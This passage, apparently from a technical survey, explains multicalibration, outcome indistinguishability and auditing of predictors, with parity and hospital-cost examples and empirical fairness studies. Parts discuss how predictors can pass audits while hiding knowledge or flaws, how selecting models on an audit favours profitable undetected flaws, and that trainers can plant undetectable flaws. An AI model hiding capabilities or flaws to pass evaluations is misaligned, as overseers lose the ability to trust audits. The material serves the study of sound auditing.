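Hu and colleagues also point out that well-chosen tests can direct scarce data to the errors that matter. A self-driving car that misses an obstruction 1 per cent of the time might miss only leaves, or it might miss parked vehicles. A developer who can't collect enough data to make the overall error tiny can still use a test for large obstructions to require accuracy where a mistake would be dangerous.

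### An outcome that no nine features reveal

A predictor can be correct on average in every group its auditors check and still be off by 0.5 for every person. Suppose each person has ten yes/no features, each set by an independent fair coin toss, and the outcome occurs exactly when an odd number of them are yes. The predictor assigns everyone a probability of 0.5.

An auditor checks every group defined by fixing the values of at most nine of ten yes-or-no features, such as "feature 2 is yes and feature 7 is no". Each feature can be fixed at yes, fixed at no or left free, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Excluding the 2^10 = 1,024 that fix all ten leaves 58,025 groups, including the whole population.

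In each of these groups, at least one feature is still a fair coin toss. Whatever the other features are, that toss makes the number of yes answers odd half the time. The true rate is therefore exactly 0.5 in all 58,025 groups, which matches the prediction. This makes the predictor perfectly multiaccurate, and since everyone has the same score, it is perfectly multicalibrated too.

Yet the prediction is 0.5 for everyone, while the true rate is 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, so every prediction is off by 0.5. The test "the outcome occurred if and only if an odd number of features are yes" returns yes always on real data and half the time on the predictor's data. Its advantage is 0.5, the most any test could achieve here, because Hu and colleagues show that the largest advantage over all conceivable tests equals the average error.

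This test takes ten gates, nine to compute the parity of the features and one to compare it with the outcome. A test for one of the nine-feature groups takes nine, not counting NOT gates, so the auditor doesn't miss the parity test for lack of computing power. More computing power would not help an auditor who has only nine of the features, because every test that leaves one out, whatever the test's size, has an advantage of exactly 0.

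The auditor could add the 1,024 groups that fix all ten features, one for each combination of values. Each group has an error of 0.5 but makes up only 1/1,024 of the population, so its test has an advantage of about 0.0005. At a tolerance of 0.05, the predictor would still pass. The parity test detects the errors because it combines those of all 1,024 groups with the right signs.

This example reverses the roles in the generator that appends a parity bit to a string of random bits. The generator's output imitated a random string, whereas here the real population has the parity structure and the predictor supplies an outcome that is independent of the features. The same tests have the same advantages in both cases because an advantage doesn't depend on which source is real.

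If the class contains the parity test, the audit-and-correct procedure repairs the predictor in one round. Δ is 0.5, and d is 1 for people with an odd number of yes answers and −1 for everyone else. The correction therefore moves every prediction from 0.5 to the correct 1 or 0. Without the parity test, the procedure stops before making any correction.

### When a failing test is hard to find

Even if the class contains the right test, the auditor has to find it. Suppose people have 100 features and the outcome depends on the parity of ten of them, but nobody knows which ten, and chance reverses the outcome for one person in ten. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten features. Each choice gives a test of ten gates, and the right one has an advantage of 0.4 against a predictor that gives everyone 0.5.

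Two hundred records are enough to identify the correct parity. It should match about 180 outcomes, while any other parity should match about 100, and the chance that even one of the 17 trillion wrong choices matches 160 or more is below half a per cent. But an auditor who tries a million choices per second needs up to 200 days to try them all. With 1,000 features instead of 100, it would take more than 8 billion years. Without the random reversals, the auditor could find the right features quickly by solving a system of linear equations. With them, some methods are faster than trying every choice, but no known method stays fast as both the number of features and the size of the hidden set grow.

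The formula for Δ shows why this difficulty is general. The predictor's errors are p* − p, and a test fails when its d is correlated with them. To find a failing test, the auditor has to search a class of functions for one that fits noisy data better than chance, when perhaps none fits perfectly. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning. Dwork and colleagues describe it as notoriously hard, and they credit Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with showing in 2018 that the search for a failing group requires it. They write that for an arbitrary class, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method is much faster than trying every test, even when the tests don't see the predictions.

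If a class of groups has an efficient agnostic learner, an efficient algorithm can produce a multicalibrated predictor for that class. Some classes have enough structure for such a learner to exist, and small classes allow an exhaustive search.

The limit of 100 corrections therefore applies only to the number of rounds, and a single round may take too long to finish. An auditor can honestly certify that the predictor passes every test in the class only after searching the whole class and finding no failing test, because an incomplete search could have missed one.

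### Predictors larger than their tests

The same procedure also bounds the size a predictor needs to pass. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, a general theorem about imitating complicated functions. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) states the lemma for circuits, where it gives the familiar bound that a predictor of size O(s/ε²), meaning at most a fixed multiple of s/ε², can fool all tests of size s.

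Each correction adds Δ × d(i) to the predictor. Computing d(i) takes two copies of the failing test, one with the outcome set to "occurred" and one with it set to "did not occur", plus some arithmetic, which Dwork and colleagues assume takes no more gates than a third copy. After 100 corrections, the predictor therefore contains at most about 300 times as many gates as a single test. This bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the true function.

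The predictor is larger than its tests because it is built from them. The Nisan-Wigderson generators may also use more computing power than the tests they fool. Unlike those generators, the predictor requires no unproven assumption, because it doesn't have to stretch a short seed. It can toss a new coin for every person, and it gets its information about the target from real outcomes.

The size grows much faster if the tests may query the predictor about other people. A test that makes q queries contains q copies of the current predictor, so each corrected version contains 2q + 1 copies of the one before. With ten queries per test and 100 corrections, the bound is about 10^132 times the size of a test. Dwork and colleagues write the bound as s × q^O(1/ε²).

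Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan gave a counterexample showing that no construction can always produce a predictor that fools tests larger than itself. They fix the predictor's maximum size, s', then draw the target function at random from a family in which the values on any t inputs are independent, with t somewhat larger than s'. One such family uses polynomials whose degree grows with s'.

Any one circuit is very unlikely to match a random function on noticeably more than half its inputs. There are many circuits of size s', but few enough that, with this much independence, probably none of them matches the target well. Ignoring small factors, a circuit of size about n × s' can compute the target exactly, where n is the number of bits in a person's record. A test of that size computes the target and compares it with the outcome. It returns yes always on real data, but only a little more than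 half the time on the predictor's data. So for any predictor size chosen in advance, there is a target for which a single test, only about n times larger, can distinguish real data from the data of every predictor of that size.

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan gave a second counterexample of this kind. According to Dwork and Tankala, a 2018 result added another limit by showing that any construction that only runs the tests, without using any knowledge of how they work, must call them on the order of 1/ε² times.

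### Choosing the size after the target

The counterexample fixes the predictor's size first and then chooses a target that defeats predictors of that size. Dwork and Tankala instead fix the target first and then look for a size at which some predictor fools tests much larger than itself. The target that defeats predictors of size s' can't defeat predictors a little more than n times larger, because a predictor that large can compute the target exactly.

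The same procedure can construct a supersimulator if the tests grow with the predictor. Suppose the tests have size s^100, where s is the predictor's current size. If the predictor passes all of them, it is a supersimulator. If it fails one, the procedure adds the correction, which increases the predictor's size to roughly s^100. The next audit allows tests of that new size raised to the power of 100. Each correction still reduces the squared distance to the target by about ε². At a tolerance of 0.1, the proof shows that a predictor must pass after at most 33 corrections.

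The sizes grow very quickly, from n to n^100 after one correction, n^(10,000) after two and about n^(10^66) after 33. Dwork and Tankala state a looser bound, that a good size always exists between n and n^(10^300).

This upper limit is a fixed power of n, however complicated the target is, so theorists can use it in proofs about what happens as n grows. Dwork and Tankala use it to characterize which properties of a function an efficient algorithm can test from a few samples.

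For a real data set, the upper limit is far too large to be useful. A table listing the target's value for each of the 2^n possible records would pass every test, since it computes the target exactly. That table is smaller than n^(10^300) unless n is above about 10^303, and no physical record could contain that many bits. The theorem therefore neither guarantees nor rules out that a hospital can build a supersimulator of practical size. A good size may come early in the sequence, as it does when no test in reach can predict the outcome at all and a constant prediction passes immediately.

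With a supersimulator, it also doesn't matter whether the auditor shows a test each person's score, because a test sufficiently larger than the predictor can compute the score itself. Dwork and Tankala point out that a predictor that fools such tests is automatically multicalibrated, after some rounding of its scores.

### Networks trained only to minimize error

Developers usually train a neural network to reduce its prediction error rather than run an audit-and-correct procedure. A 2024 theorem gives a reason this might produce multicalibration anyway. As Dwork and Tankala report it, minimizing squared error over all neural networks of a given size implies multicalibration for all but a limited number of "unlucky" sizes.

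The argument is similar to the one for supersimulators. Suppose the best network of size t fails some test in the class. Correcting for that test adds c to the network's size and lowers its squared error by more than ε², and the best network of size t + c must be at least that good. So in the list of sizes t, t + c, t + 2c and so on, each failure is followed by a drop of more than ε² in the best squared error at the next size. If even the smallest network can predict 1/2 for everyone, the best squared error starts at 1/4 or less, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) such drops. At a tolerance of ε = 0.05, no more than 100 sizes in the list can fail, however long the list is.

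The argument also suggests a way to recognize a good network size. If the best networks of sizes t and t + c have errors within ε² of each other, then the smaller one passes every test in the class.

The theorem is about the best network of each size, measured on the whole population. Actual training uses a limited sample and may stop at a network that is far from the best. A correction could then still lower the error, so the conclusion no longer follows. Checking that a network is the best of its size can be as hard as searching for a failing test, because an undiscovered failing test is one way a slightly larger network could do better. The theorem gives a good reason to expect well-trained networks to pass simple audits, but it can't replace running the audit on a particular network.

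The class still has limits. In the example with ten features, if the networks are too small to compute parity or anything correlated with it, the best of them predicts 0.5 for everyone. It has the lowest error of any network its size and passes every test that small networks can express.

### Where the copy differs from the original

A generator is meant to imitate uniformly random bits, whose distribution is known exactly. A tester can work out how often a test should return yes on random bits, or produce as many random strings as the test needs. But an auditor has to compare a predictor with reality, which is known only through records of past outcomes. Every advantage measured in an audit is therefore an estimate, and it applies to the population that the records came from.

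The tests compare outcomes, but Dwork and colleagues also consider tests that compare the probabilities themselves. Suppose a test receives a real outcome along with either the true probability or the predicted one, and returns no with a chance equal to the gap between the outcome and the probability it received. If the world is deterministic, the true probability always equals the outcome, so the test always returns yes. With the predicted probability, it returns no at a rate equal to the predictor's average error. A predictor could therefore fool this test only if its predictions were close to the true probabilities, which no practical predictor could achieve when those probabilities are too hard to compute.

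New information can also break a predictor's guarantee. Random bits stay random whatever else a tester measures, but a new blood test may separate patients who looked alike before. Statistical tests that use its results can then detect errors that were invisible in the old records. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding the new feature to the records, enlarging the test class and continuing to correct the existing predictor. This preserves the progress from earlier corrections, because the squared distance continues to fall from where it was. At a tolerance of 0.05, the total is still at most 100 corrections, however many features are added, provided that the population and its true probabilities stay the same.

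A predictor has less to imitate than a generator, which has to produce the whole string. In an audit of a predictor, the people and their files are real in both sets of data and only the outcomes differ, so the predictor has to supply just one plausible bit for each person.

The tolerances also differ. Cryptographers want advantages that fall faster than one over any polynomial, while audits of predictors typically work with a few per cent. One reason is that building a predictor to a much smaller tolerance could take too many corrections. At a tolerance of ε = 2^−40, the limit of 1/(4ε²) is about 3 × 10^23 corrections. The other reason is that auditors have too little data. For a test that returns yes about half the time, detecting an advantage of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² records. Even with a record of every one of 8 billion people, an auditor could not reliably detect an advantage much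 smaller than 0.00001.

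## Proofs about what a passed audit implies when the optimizer is stronger

If a predictor passes an audit, no test in the class has an advantage above ε, regardless of how the predictor was built. This holds even if the optimizer that built it had a million times the auditor's computing power and knew every test in advance. Suppose a company learns that the auditor will compare the average prediction for patients over 60 with their complication rate. The company can still pass that test only if the average prediction is within the tolerance of that rate.

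The inequality is about the whole population, but the auditor estimates each advantage from a sample of records. A company that has seen those records can fit its predictions to the patients in them and be wrong about everyone else. For the audit to be valid, the auditor must therefore draw fresh records after the company has fixed its predictor.

### When the tests can compute the truth

Suppose the auditor sees each patient's prediction p(i) and the class contains tests that can compute the true probability p*(i). One such test returns yes exactly when the outcome occurred and the prediction is above p*(i). For a patient whose prediction is too high, it returns yes with probability p*(i) on real data and p(i) on the predictor's data. For any other patient, it always returns no. Its advantage is therefore the average amount by which predictions are too high, with all other patients counted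 as 0. If the predictor passes, this average is at most ε.

The mirror-image test, "the outcome occurred and the prediction is below the true probability", limits the average amount by which predictions are too low in the same way. Adding the two gives

E[|p*(i) − p(i)|] ≤ 2ε.

At a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the average error is at most 0.1, so at most a fifth of the patients can have predictions off by 0.5 or more. Merging the two tests halves the bound on the average error. The merged test returns yes if the outcome occurred for a patient whose prediction was too low, or did not occur for a patient whose prediction was too high. Its advantage equals the whole average error, so that error is at most ε.

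The proof doesn't depend on how hard the predictor is to compute, because the tests take each prediction from the record. If the true risk follows a formula in age, weight and blood pressure that the tests can evaluate, the same limit on error applies even to a company with ten thousand times the auditor's computing power. The auditor needs enough computing power to evaluate that formula, but doesn't need as much as the company has.

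This changes if the auditor can't see the predictions. A test would then have to compute p(i) as well to identify the patients whose predictions are too high, so it would need to match the optimizer too. The exception is when every outcome is certain. The test "the outcome equals p*" then always returns yes on real data and returns no on the predictor's data at a rate equal to the average error. The parity test in the ten-feature example worked this way. Dwork and colleagues point out that an audit without access to the predictions also forces the predictor to be close to p* if it includes a test for every possible group of people, but that some of those tests must be inefficient.

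The auditor does not need to know the true probabilities p*. If some circuit computes p*, the class of all circuits up to a slightly larger size contains both tests, even if nobody has found that circuit. Any predictor that passes every test in the class is within 2ε of p* on average, but certifying that it passes them all can still require searching the whole class.

The auditor can also run the two tests with an approximate model q in place of p*. Suppose q has an average error of η. For patients with p above q, the gap p − q is the sum of p − p*, whose average the test limits to ε, and p* − q, which is q's error. The same reasoning applies to patients with p below q, so p and q differ by at most 2ε + η on average, and p and p* by at most 2ε + 2η. With a tolerance ε of 0.01 and η of 0.04, any company that passes has an average error of at most 0.10.

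### When the tests contain the decision

Often nobody can compute the true probabilities, but people who use a predictor mainly need it to lead to good decisions. An auditor can check this directly by including the decision and its losses in the test class.

Suppose a hospital is deciding which surgical patients get a reserved intensive-care bed. Each reserved bed costs $4,000, and a complication in a patient without one costs $10,000. A reserved bed covers the cost of a complication but doesn't affect whether one occurs. If the predictions were the true probabilities, the cheapest policy would be to reserve a bed whenever the predicted risk is at least 0.4, because 0.4 × $10,000 is $4,000.

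The hospital can use the predictions to forecast the average cost of this policy. A reserved bed costs the same whether or not a complication occurs, so the forecast can be wrong only for patients without one. Its error is $10,000 times the advantage of the test "the prediction was below 0.4 and a complication occurred". If the class contains that test and the tolerance is 0.01, the forecast is within $100 per patient of the real cost.

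The hospital may also want to know whether a simpler policy, such as giving a bed to everyone over 70, would be cheaper. The test "the patient is 70 or younger and a complication occurred" limits the forecast error for that policy to $100 as well. The two policies then compare as follows.

1. The real cost of acting on the predictions is at most $100 above its forecast.
2. That forecast is no higher than the forecast for the over-70 policy. In the predictor's own data, the predictions are the true probabilities, so no policy is cheaper than acting on them.
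3. The forecast for the over-70 policy is at most $100 above its real cost.

Acting on the predictions therefore costs at most $200 per patient more than the over-70 policy. Passing two very small tests guarantees this against any optimizer, even if the predictions are far from the true probabilities.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this argument. A loss function assigns a number, the loss, to each combination of action and outcome. Each test in the paper takes one loss function and one rival policy and computes how much the rival's loss exceeds the loss from acting on the predictions. A predictor that fools all of these tests satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability. Such a predictor is also an omnipredictor, which means that for every loss function in a stated family, acting on its predictions gives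 a loss at most ε higher than that of the best policy in a stated collection. Hospitals with different bed costs can therefore use the same omnipredictor without retraining it.

Gopalan and colleagues divide the requirement into two parts, one for each forecast in the example. Calibration is enough to accurately forecast the loss from acting on the predictions. Accurately forecasting the loss of every rival policy is a form of multiaccuracy. When the rivals are yes-or-no policies, such as giving a bed to everyone over 70, it is enough for any bounded loss function that the predictions are calibrated in the whole population and accurate on average in the groups the policies select. Achieving both takes little more computation than multiaccuracy alone and much less than multicalibration.

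*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* proves a converse for users who have an action whose cost doesn't depend on the outcome, such as reserving a hospital bed for $4,000. Reserving a bed for every patient costs $4,000 per patient both in reality and in the forecast. So if the forecast accurately predicts the cost difference between that policy and the hospital's own, it must also accurately predict the cost of the hospital's own policy. Loss outcome indistinguishability therefore requires a form of calibration as well as a form of multiaccuracy.

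Decision calibration, from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), is a related guarantee. The forecaster announces a set of loss functions, and users check whether theirs is in it. If it is, the loss they calculate from the predictions matches their real loss, and they cannot do better by adopting the decision rule that suits another loss function in the set. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the idea to a wider range of losses. Ordinary calibration covers every loss function at once. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes its two benefits as "no surprises" about the loss and "no regrets" about acting on the prediction. Decision calibration and ordinary calibration both compare a decision rule only with other ways of using the same predictions, so neither rules out that a policy based directly on age would have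 a lower loss.

The cost guarantee can fail when a user's decision falls outside the class. Suppose 30 per cent of the patients have a prediction of 0.05 and a true rate of 0.25, while another 30 per cent have a prediction of 0.35 and a true rate of 0.15. If the predictions for everyone else are accurate, the errors cancel in the test for predictions below 0.4, and the predictor passes with an advantage of 0. The price of a bed then falls to $1,000, so the hospital reserves one whenever the prediction is at least 0.1. The patients with a prediction of 0.05 go without a bed and cost $2,500 each instead of the forecast $500, which raises the hospital's average cost per patient to $600 above the forecast. A test for predictions below 0.1 would have shown an advantage of 0.06.

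An average over all patients can also hide a poor result for a small group. Rothblum describes a method, from joint work with Yona, that builds a test for each combination of a group and a rival policy. The test takes a batch of records and checks whether acting on the predictions does about as well for the group's members as the rival policy would. In the hospital example, adding "and the patient is in the group" to both tests limits the extra cost per member to $200 divided by the group's share of patients, or $1,000 for a group that makes up 20 per cent. The method doesn't work for every measure of performance. When the measure is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, sometimes no single predictor can do well in all the groups at once.

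### Two halves that no efficient test can tell apart

Neither kind of guarantee makes a company share what it knows. In the population from Dwork and colleagues discussed earlier, the outcome is certain for one half and impossible for the other. If h(i) is the true outcome for individual i, 1 or 0, and no efficient procedure guesses h(i) with probability above 1/2 + δ, then a predictor that gives everyone 1/2 passes every efficient test at a tolerance of δ.

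The proof turns a test into a way of guessing, using the d(i) from the formula for a test's advantage. Guess that h(i) is 1 when d(i) is 1, guess 0 when d(i) is −1, and toss a coin otherwise. The guess is right with probability

1/2 + E[(h(i) − 1/2) × d(i)],

and the second term is exactly the test's advantage with its sign. If it is negative, reverse the guesses. A test with an advantage above δ would therefore guess the halves better than any efficient procedure can. So the predictor passes, although it is off by 0.5 for every person. Querying the predictor or reading its code doesn't help the auditor either, because the code only returns 1/2.

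The generator that hid a string x behind a one-way function f is an example. Let each person's record contain f(x) and y, with x and y different for each person, and let the outcome be the inner product x·y mod 2, which no efficient procedure predicts noticeably better than a coin toss. An optimizer that chose the strings x knows every outcome, and one that didn't can still find x if it is powerful enough to try every possibility. If x has 40 bits, this takes a thousand machines about 18 minutes per person, as did the earlier search through 40-bit seeds. If no faster method exists, a test that must finish within a second cannot find x.

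A company that knows the halves can choose from several predictors. For each, the table shows its distance from the truth and the largest advantage of any efficient test, omitting terms of about size δ. Hospitals A and B each treat half the patients and have the same mix of outcomes.

| Predictor | Average error | Largest advantage if tests don't see predictions | Largest advantage if tests see predictions |
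|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 for everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The true outcome at hospital A, 1/2 at hospital B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 if the outcome will occur, 0.2 if not | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 if the outcome will occur, 1/2 if not | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 if the outcome will occur, 1 if not | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Even when the audit has access to the predictions, it accepts the true outcomes, the constant 1/2 and the predictor that informs only hospital A. The company chooses among these according to its objective. A company that wants the smallest error publishes the true outcomes, and one that wants to save on computing publishes 1/2. One that sells a premium service can give the true outcomes to hospital A, which pays for them, and 1/2 to hospital B.

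If a bed costs $4,000, hospital A reserves beds only for the half of its patients who need them and spends an average of $2,000 per patient. Hospital B reserves a bed for every patient and spends $4,000 on each. The cost guarantee still holds at hospital B, because no efficient policy there is noticeably cheaper than reserving a bed for everyone. The guarantee ensures only that the hospital won't do much worse than the policies the tests cover, so the hospital can still miss the $2,000 per patient that the company's knowledge could save.

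The table also shows that an audit can reject a predictor that is better for its users than one it accepts. The predictor that gives 1 to people who will have the outcome and 1/2 to everyone else is closer to the truth than the constant 1/2, but it fails the simplest test, "the outcome occurred", because its average prediction is 0.75 when the true rate is 0.5. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* proves that moving any person's prediction towards the true probability never increases the average loss from decisions based on it. An omnipredictor remains an omnipredictor after such changes, even if its overall average becomes wrong by 1/4. An audit may therefore fail a company for revealing part of what it knows when the company would have passed by revealing nothing.

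Passing the audit also doesn't show how much more the company knows. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that passing an evaluation sets a lower limit, but no upper limit, on the distinctions an AI system can make. A somewhat more powerful auditor may not help, because some predictors, called supersimulators, fool tests larger than themselves.

### What seeing the predictions adds

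Efficient tests without access to the predictions can accept a predictor that is exactly backwards, giving 0 to everyone who will have the outcome and 1 to everyone who will not. Its error for each person is 2 × (h(i) − 1/2), twice the error of the constant predictor, so every test's advantage also doubles, to at most 2δ. An auditor who sees the predictions can detect this by testing whether each outcome matches its prediction, because real outcomes never match and outcomes drawn from the predictions always do.

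A milder version of the survival program predicts 0.7 for half the patients and 0.3 for the other half, instead of 1 or 0. Every patient's true probability is still 1/2. The company assigns the predictions using a secret pseudorandom rule, and without the key no efficient procedure can guess which prediction a patient gets with probability above 1/2 + δ.

The secret rule determines whether each prediction is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. A test without access to the predictions can have an advantage only if its d(i) is correlated with the directions of these errors. Such a correlation could be used to guess the rule, so the test's advantage is at most 0.4δ. A test with access to the predictions can return yes when the prediction was 0.7 and the outcome occurred. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on real data and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on the predictor's data, so the test's advantage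 is 0.10. It needs neither the key nor much computing power, because the company has already computed the predictions and the record contains them.

The secret rule also costs the hospital money. With beds at $4,000, the hospital reserves them for the half of patients with a prediction of 0.7 and not for the half with 0.3. It expects to spend $4,000 on each patient in the first half and $3,000 on each in the second, or $3,500 on average. The patients without beds actually cost $5,000 each, which raises the average to $4,500. The $1,000 gap is $10,000 times the advantage of 0.10. Ignoring the predictions and reserving a bed for everyone would have cost $4,000 per patient.

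Gopalan and Hu discuss a measure of this kind of loss called the Calibration Decision Loss, which is the most that any user whose payoffs range from 0 to 1 can lose by trusting the predictions instead of adjusting them optimally. If $10,000 counts as 1, the hospital's avoidable loss of $500 is 0.05, so the predictor's Calibration Decision Loss is at least 0.05.

Perfect calibration lets the optimizer pool people with different risks and score them all at the pool's average, but it doesn't allow different scores for pools with the same average risk. The secret rule fails because it gives different scores to patients who are alike, while the constant 1/2 passes because it only hides a real difference. Multicalibration also limits pooling, because sizeable groups in the collection can't have clearly different outcome rates among people with the same score. The optimizer can still pool a group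 with others if no one else can recognize that group.

An auditor who can query the predictor can uncover some of what the published predictions hide. Suppose h depends on a patient's medical file but not on the hospital. An auditor can take a patient from hospital B, change the hospital in the record to A and ask for a prediction. That prediction always matches the patient's real outcome, but it matches an outcome drawn from the published 1/2 only half the time. Over the whole population, this gives the auditor an advantage of 0.25 in telling real outcomes from drawn ones. The auditor is using the company's own computation to test its predictions, which is also the idea behind the proof by Dwork and colleagues that auditors with query access can run much stronger tests. The same query reveals nothing about a company that publishes 1/2 for everyone.

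Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that the trainer of certain kinds of models can plant flaws in them that no efficient examination can find.

### Honest training and selection on the audit

These examples may seem to need a company that sets out to deceive. Most developers train a model to reduce its error, and they have no reason to look for what the audit misses. For an individual with true probability p*, the expected squared error of a prediction p is

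(p − p*)² + p* × (1 − p*).

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is smallest when p equals p*. In the example of the two halves, publishing 1/2 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while publishing the true outcomes gives 0. A company that can compute the outcomes and cares only about squared error will publish them. For such a company, more computing power can only lower the smallest error it can reach, so what the audit fails to detect does no harm.

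That argument works if developers care only about accuracy on the real population. But real developers also have other goals, which aren't necessarily dishonest. If finding one patient's outcome takes a thousand machines 18 minutes, and the audit also accepts an answer of 1/2, which takes no computation, a developer has reason to answer 1/2 simply to save computing time.

Selection can also favour a flaw that nobody is looking for. Suppose a developer trains several candidate models, discards those that fail the audit and deploys the most profitable of the rest. Each candidate independently has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, a 9 per cent chance of having a flaw that the audit detects and a 1 per cent chance of having a flaw that it misses. Suppose also that either kind of flaw makes a model more profitable than any sound one, for example because the model understates a risk that customers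 would otherwise pay to avoid.

With a single candidate, a model that passes has a 1 in 91 chance of being flawed, or about 1.1 per cent. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one has a flaw the audit misses is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, and with 500 it is above 99 per cent. When this happens, the developer deploys a flawed model because it looks like the best one that passed, even though nobody intended this and the audit worked as specified each time.

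Repairing the models that fail can make the problem worse. Suppose the developer retrains each one until it passes, and one repair in ten hides the flaw from the audit instead of removing it. The share of candidates with a hidden flaw then rises from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent. With 100 candidates, the chance of deploying a flawed model rises from 63 to about 85 per cent.

The result assumes that the flaw is profitable. If it had no effect on profit and the developer discarded the failing models, selection would not favour any passing model over another, and the chance of deploying a flawed one would be about 1.1 per cent however many candidates there were. So the argument from honest training holds only for flaws that selection does not reward. A developer cannot tell from the audit's results whether selection is rewarding a flaw, because sound models and models with hidden flaws pass alike.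 Experiments are needed to find out how strongly real training favours such flaws.

Adding tests helps, but training more candidates can cancel the gain. If new tests catch nine in ten of the flaws the audit used to miss, and the developer discards every model that fails, the chance of deploying a flawed model from 100 candidates falls from 63 per cent to just under 10. If the developer then trains 1,000 candidates, the chance returns to 63 per cent.

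## Experiments with fixed audits and growing optimization

The proofs allow a system to pass one set of tests and fail another, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Researchers have measured this by holding an audit fixed, building or tuning a system against it, and then scoring the system on tests the audit left out. The earliest experiments described here concern fairness between groups of people.

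### What audits of single attributes miss

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) starts with an invented population in which everyone is blue or green and male or female, in equal numbers. A classifier says yes to all blue men and green women and no to everyone else. Its false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who get a yes, is 50 per cent among men, women, blue people and green people. An audit that checks one attribute at a time therefore finds no disparity, although the rate is 100 per cent for blue men and 0 for blue women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It is the earlier parity example with two features instead of ten, and with the prediction rather than the outcome following the parity.

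They tested whether training produces such patterns on real data, using four data sets of 396 to 2,053 records on incomes, students' grades, bar exam results and violent crime in US communities. They scored each group by multiplying the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the population that belongs to the group and lacks the outcome. As with a test's advantage, a large gap in a small group gives a low score. A score of 0.026 means a gap of 26 percentage points if the share is 10 per cent.

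One training method equalized false positive rates only across single attributes, while a broader method equalized them across every group that a weighted sum of the protected attributes can pick out. On three of the four data sets, the single-attribute method left much more unfairness in the combined groups. On the student data, it never got the worst unfairness score below 0.002, even when the error rose by more than 3 per cent, while the broader method reached 0 with an increase of 2 per cent. On the crime data, the broader method cut the worst score from 0.026 to below 0.005, and the error rose from 12 to 16 per cent.

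The bar exam data were the exception, since equalizing single attributes was almost enough there. The small number of protected attributes doesn't explain this, because the two methods still differed widely on the income data, which had three such attributes to the bar exam data's four.

The auditor in this study could also miss unfairness. Searching all the combined groups exactly is too slow in general, so Kearns and colleagues used a fast regression method that gives only a lower bound on the unfairness. As a check, they restricted the crime data to two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and examined 400 groups one by one. At the start, 61 per cent of those groups had unfairness scores above 0.02, and after about 1,300 rounds of training none scored above 0.0028. The check covers only two of the 18 attributes, and every result in the study comes from the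 records that the classifiers trained on, so the results don't show how the classifiers would treat new people.

### Errors that an auditor finds without group labels

Kearns and colleagues told their auditor which attributes to protect, but Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, did not. They trained a network on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities to detect gender, and it was 98.4 per cent accurate on test images. They then took a smaller collection, better balanced by gender and skin colour, and used 855 of its images for the audit and 415 others for the final test.

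Their auditor is a simple regression trained to predict the network's mistakes from a compressed description of each image. The training uses the correct answers for the audit images but no annotations of skin colour. A version of the audit-and-correct procedure then adjusted the predictions, and the network passed the audit after five rounds. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on the test images. It also includes a comparison in which Kim and colleagues retrained the network's last two layers on the audit images.

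| Group | Original network | After audit and correction | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The test set has about 88 dark-skinned women, so the correction reduced the mistakes among them from roughly 35 to 11. In the second round, the images that the auditor's regression marked as most suspect were all of dark-skinned women, although nobody had specified that group. The corrected network still had an error of 12.5 per cent in this group when it passed its audit, and retraining on the same images nearly halved that error. So there were fixable mistakes that the simple regression could not find.

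The correction also increased errors on men, which the paper plays down. On a larger collection of 6,880 faces, women's error fell from 23.1 to 11.3 per cent, while men's rose from 0.7 to 3.2. Men made up 79 per cent of that collection, so the extra mistakes on men cancelled most of the gain. The paper gives an overall error of 4.1 per cent after the correction, but its figures for men and women imply about 4.9, compared with 5.4 before. Its "do no harm" theorem permits the increase for men because it allows a group's error to triple, plus a further margin.

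The result depended on the auditor's input as well as its method. When the auditor worked from the representation of the images in the network's own second-to-last layer, the error for dark-skinned women fell only to 17.0 per cent. Training a network to detect gender does little to preserve information about skin colour, and an auditor that relies on the network's internal representation loses that information too.

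Kim and colleagues could measure these gaps only because someone had labelled the test images by skin colour. The celebrity photographs had no race labels, so the researchers couldn't compute the error by race there. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) states that, without the true group attributes, no method can guarantee that a predictor is multiaccurate or multicalibrated for those groups. An auditor without group labels may still improve the predictions for a group, but can't certify the result.

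### How much ordinary training achieves

The theorem about networks trained only to minimize error suggests that many models should pass simple audits without correction. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large scale in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* For each data set, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, each containing more than 0.5 per cent of the records. They then compared the largest calibration error in any group before and after running a multicalibration algorithm.

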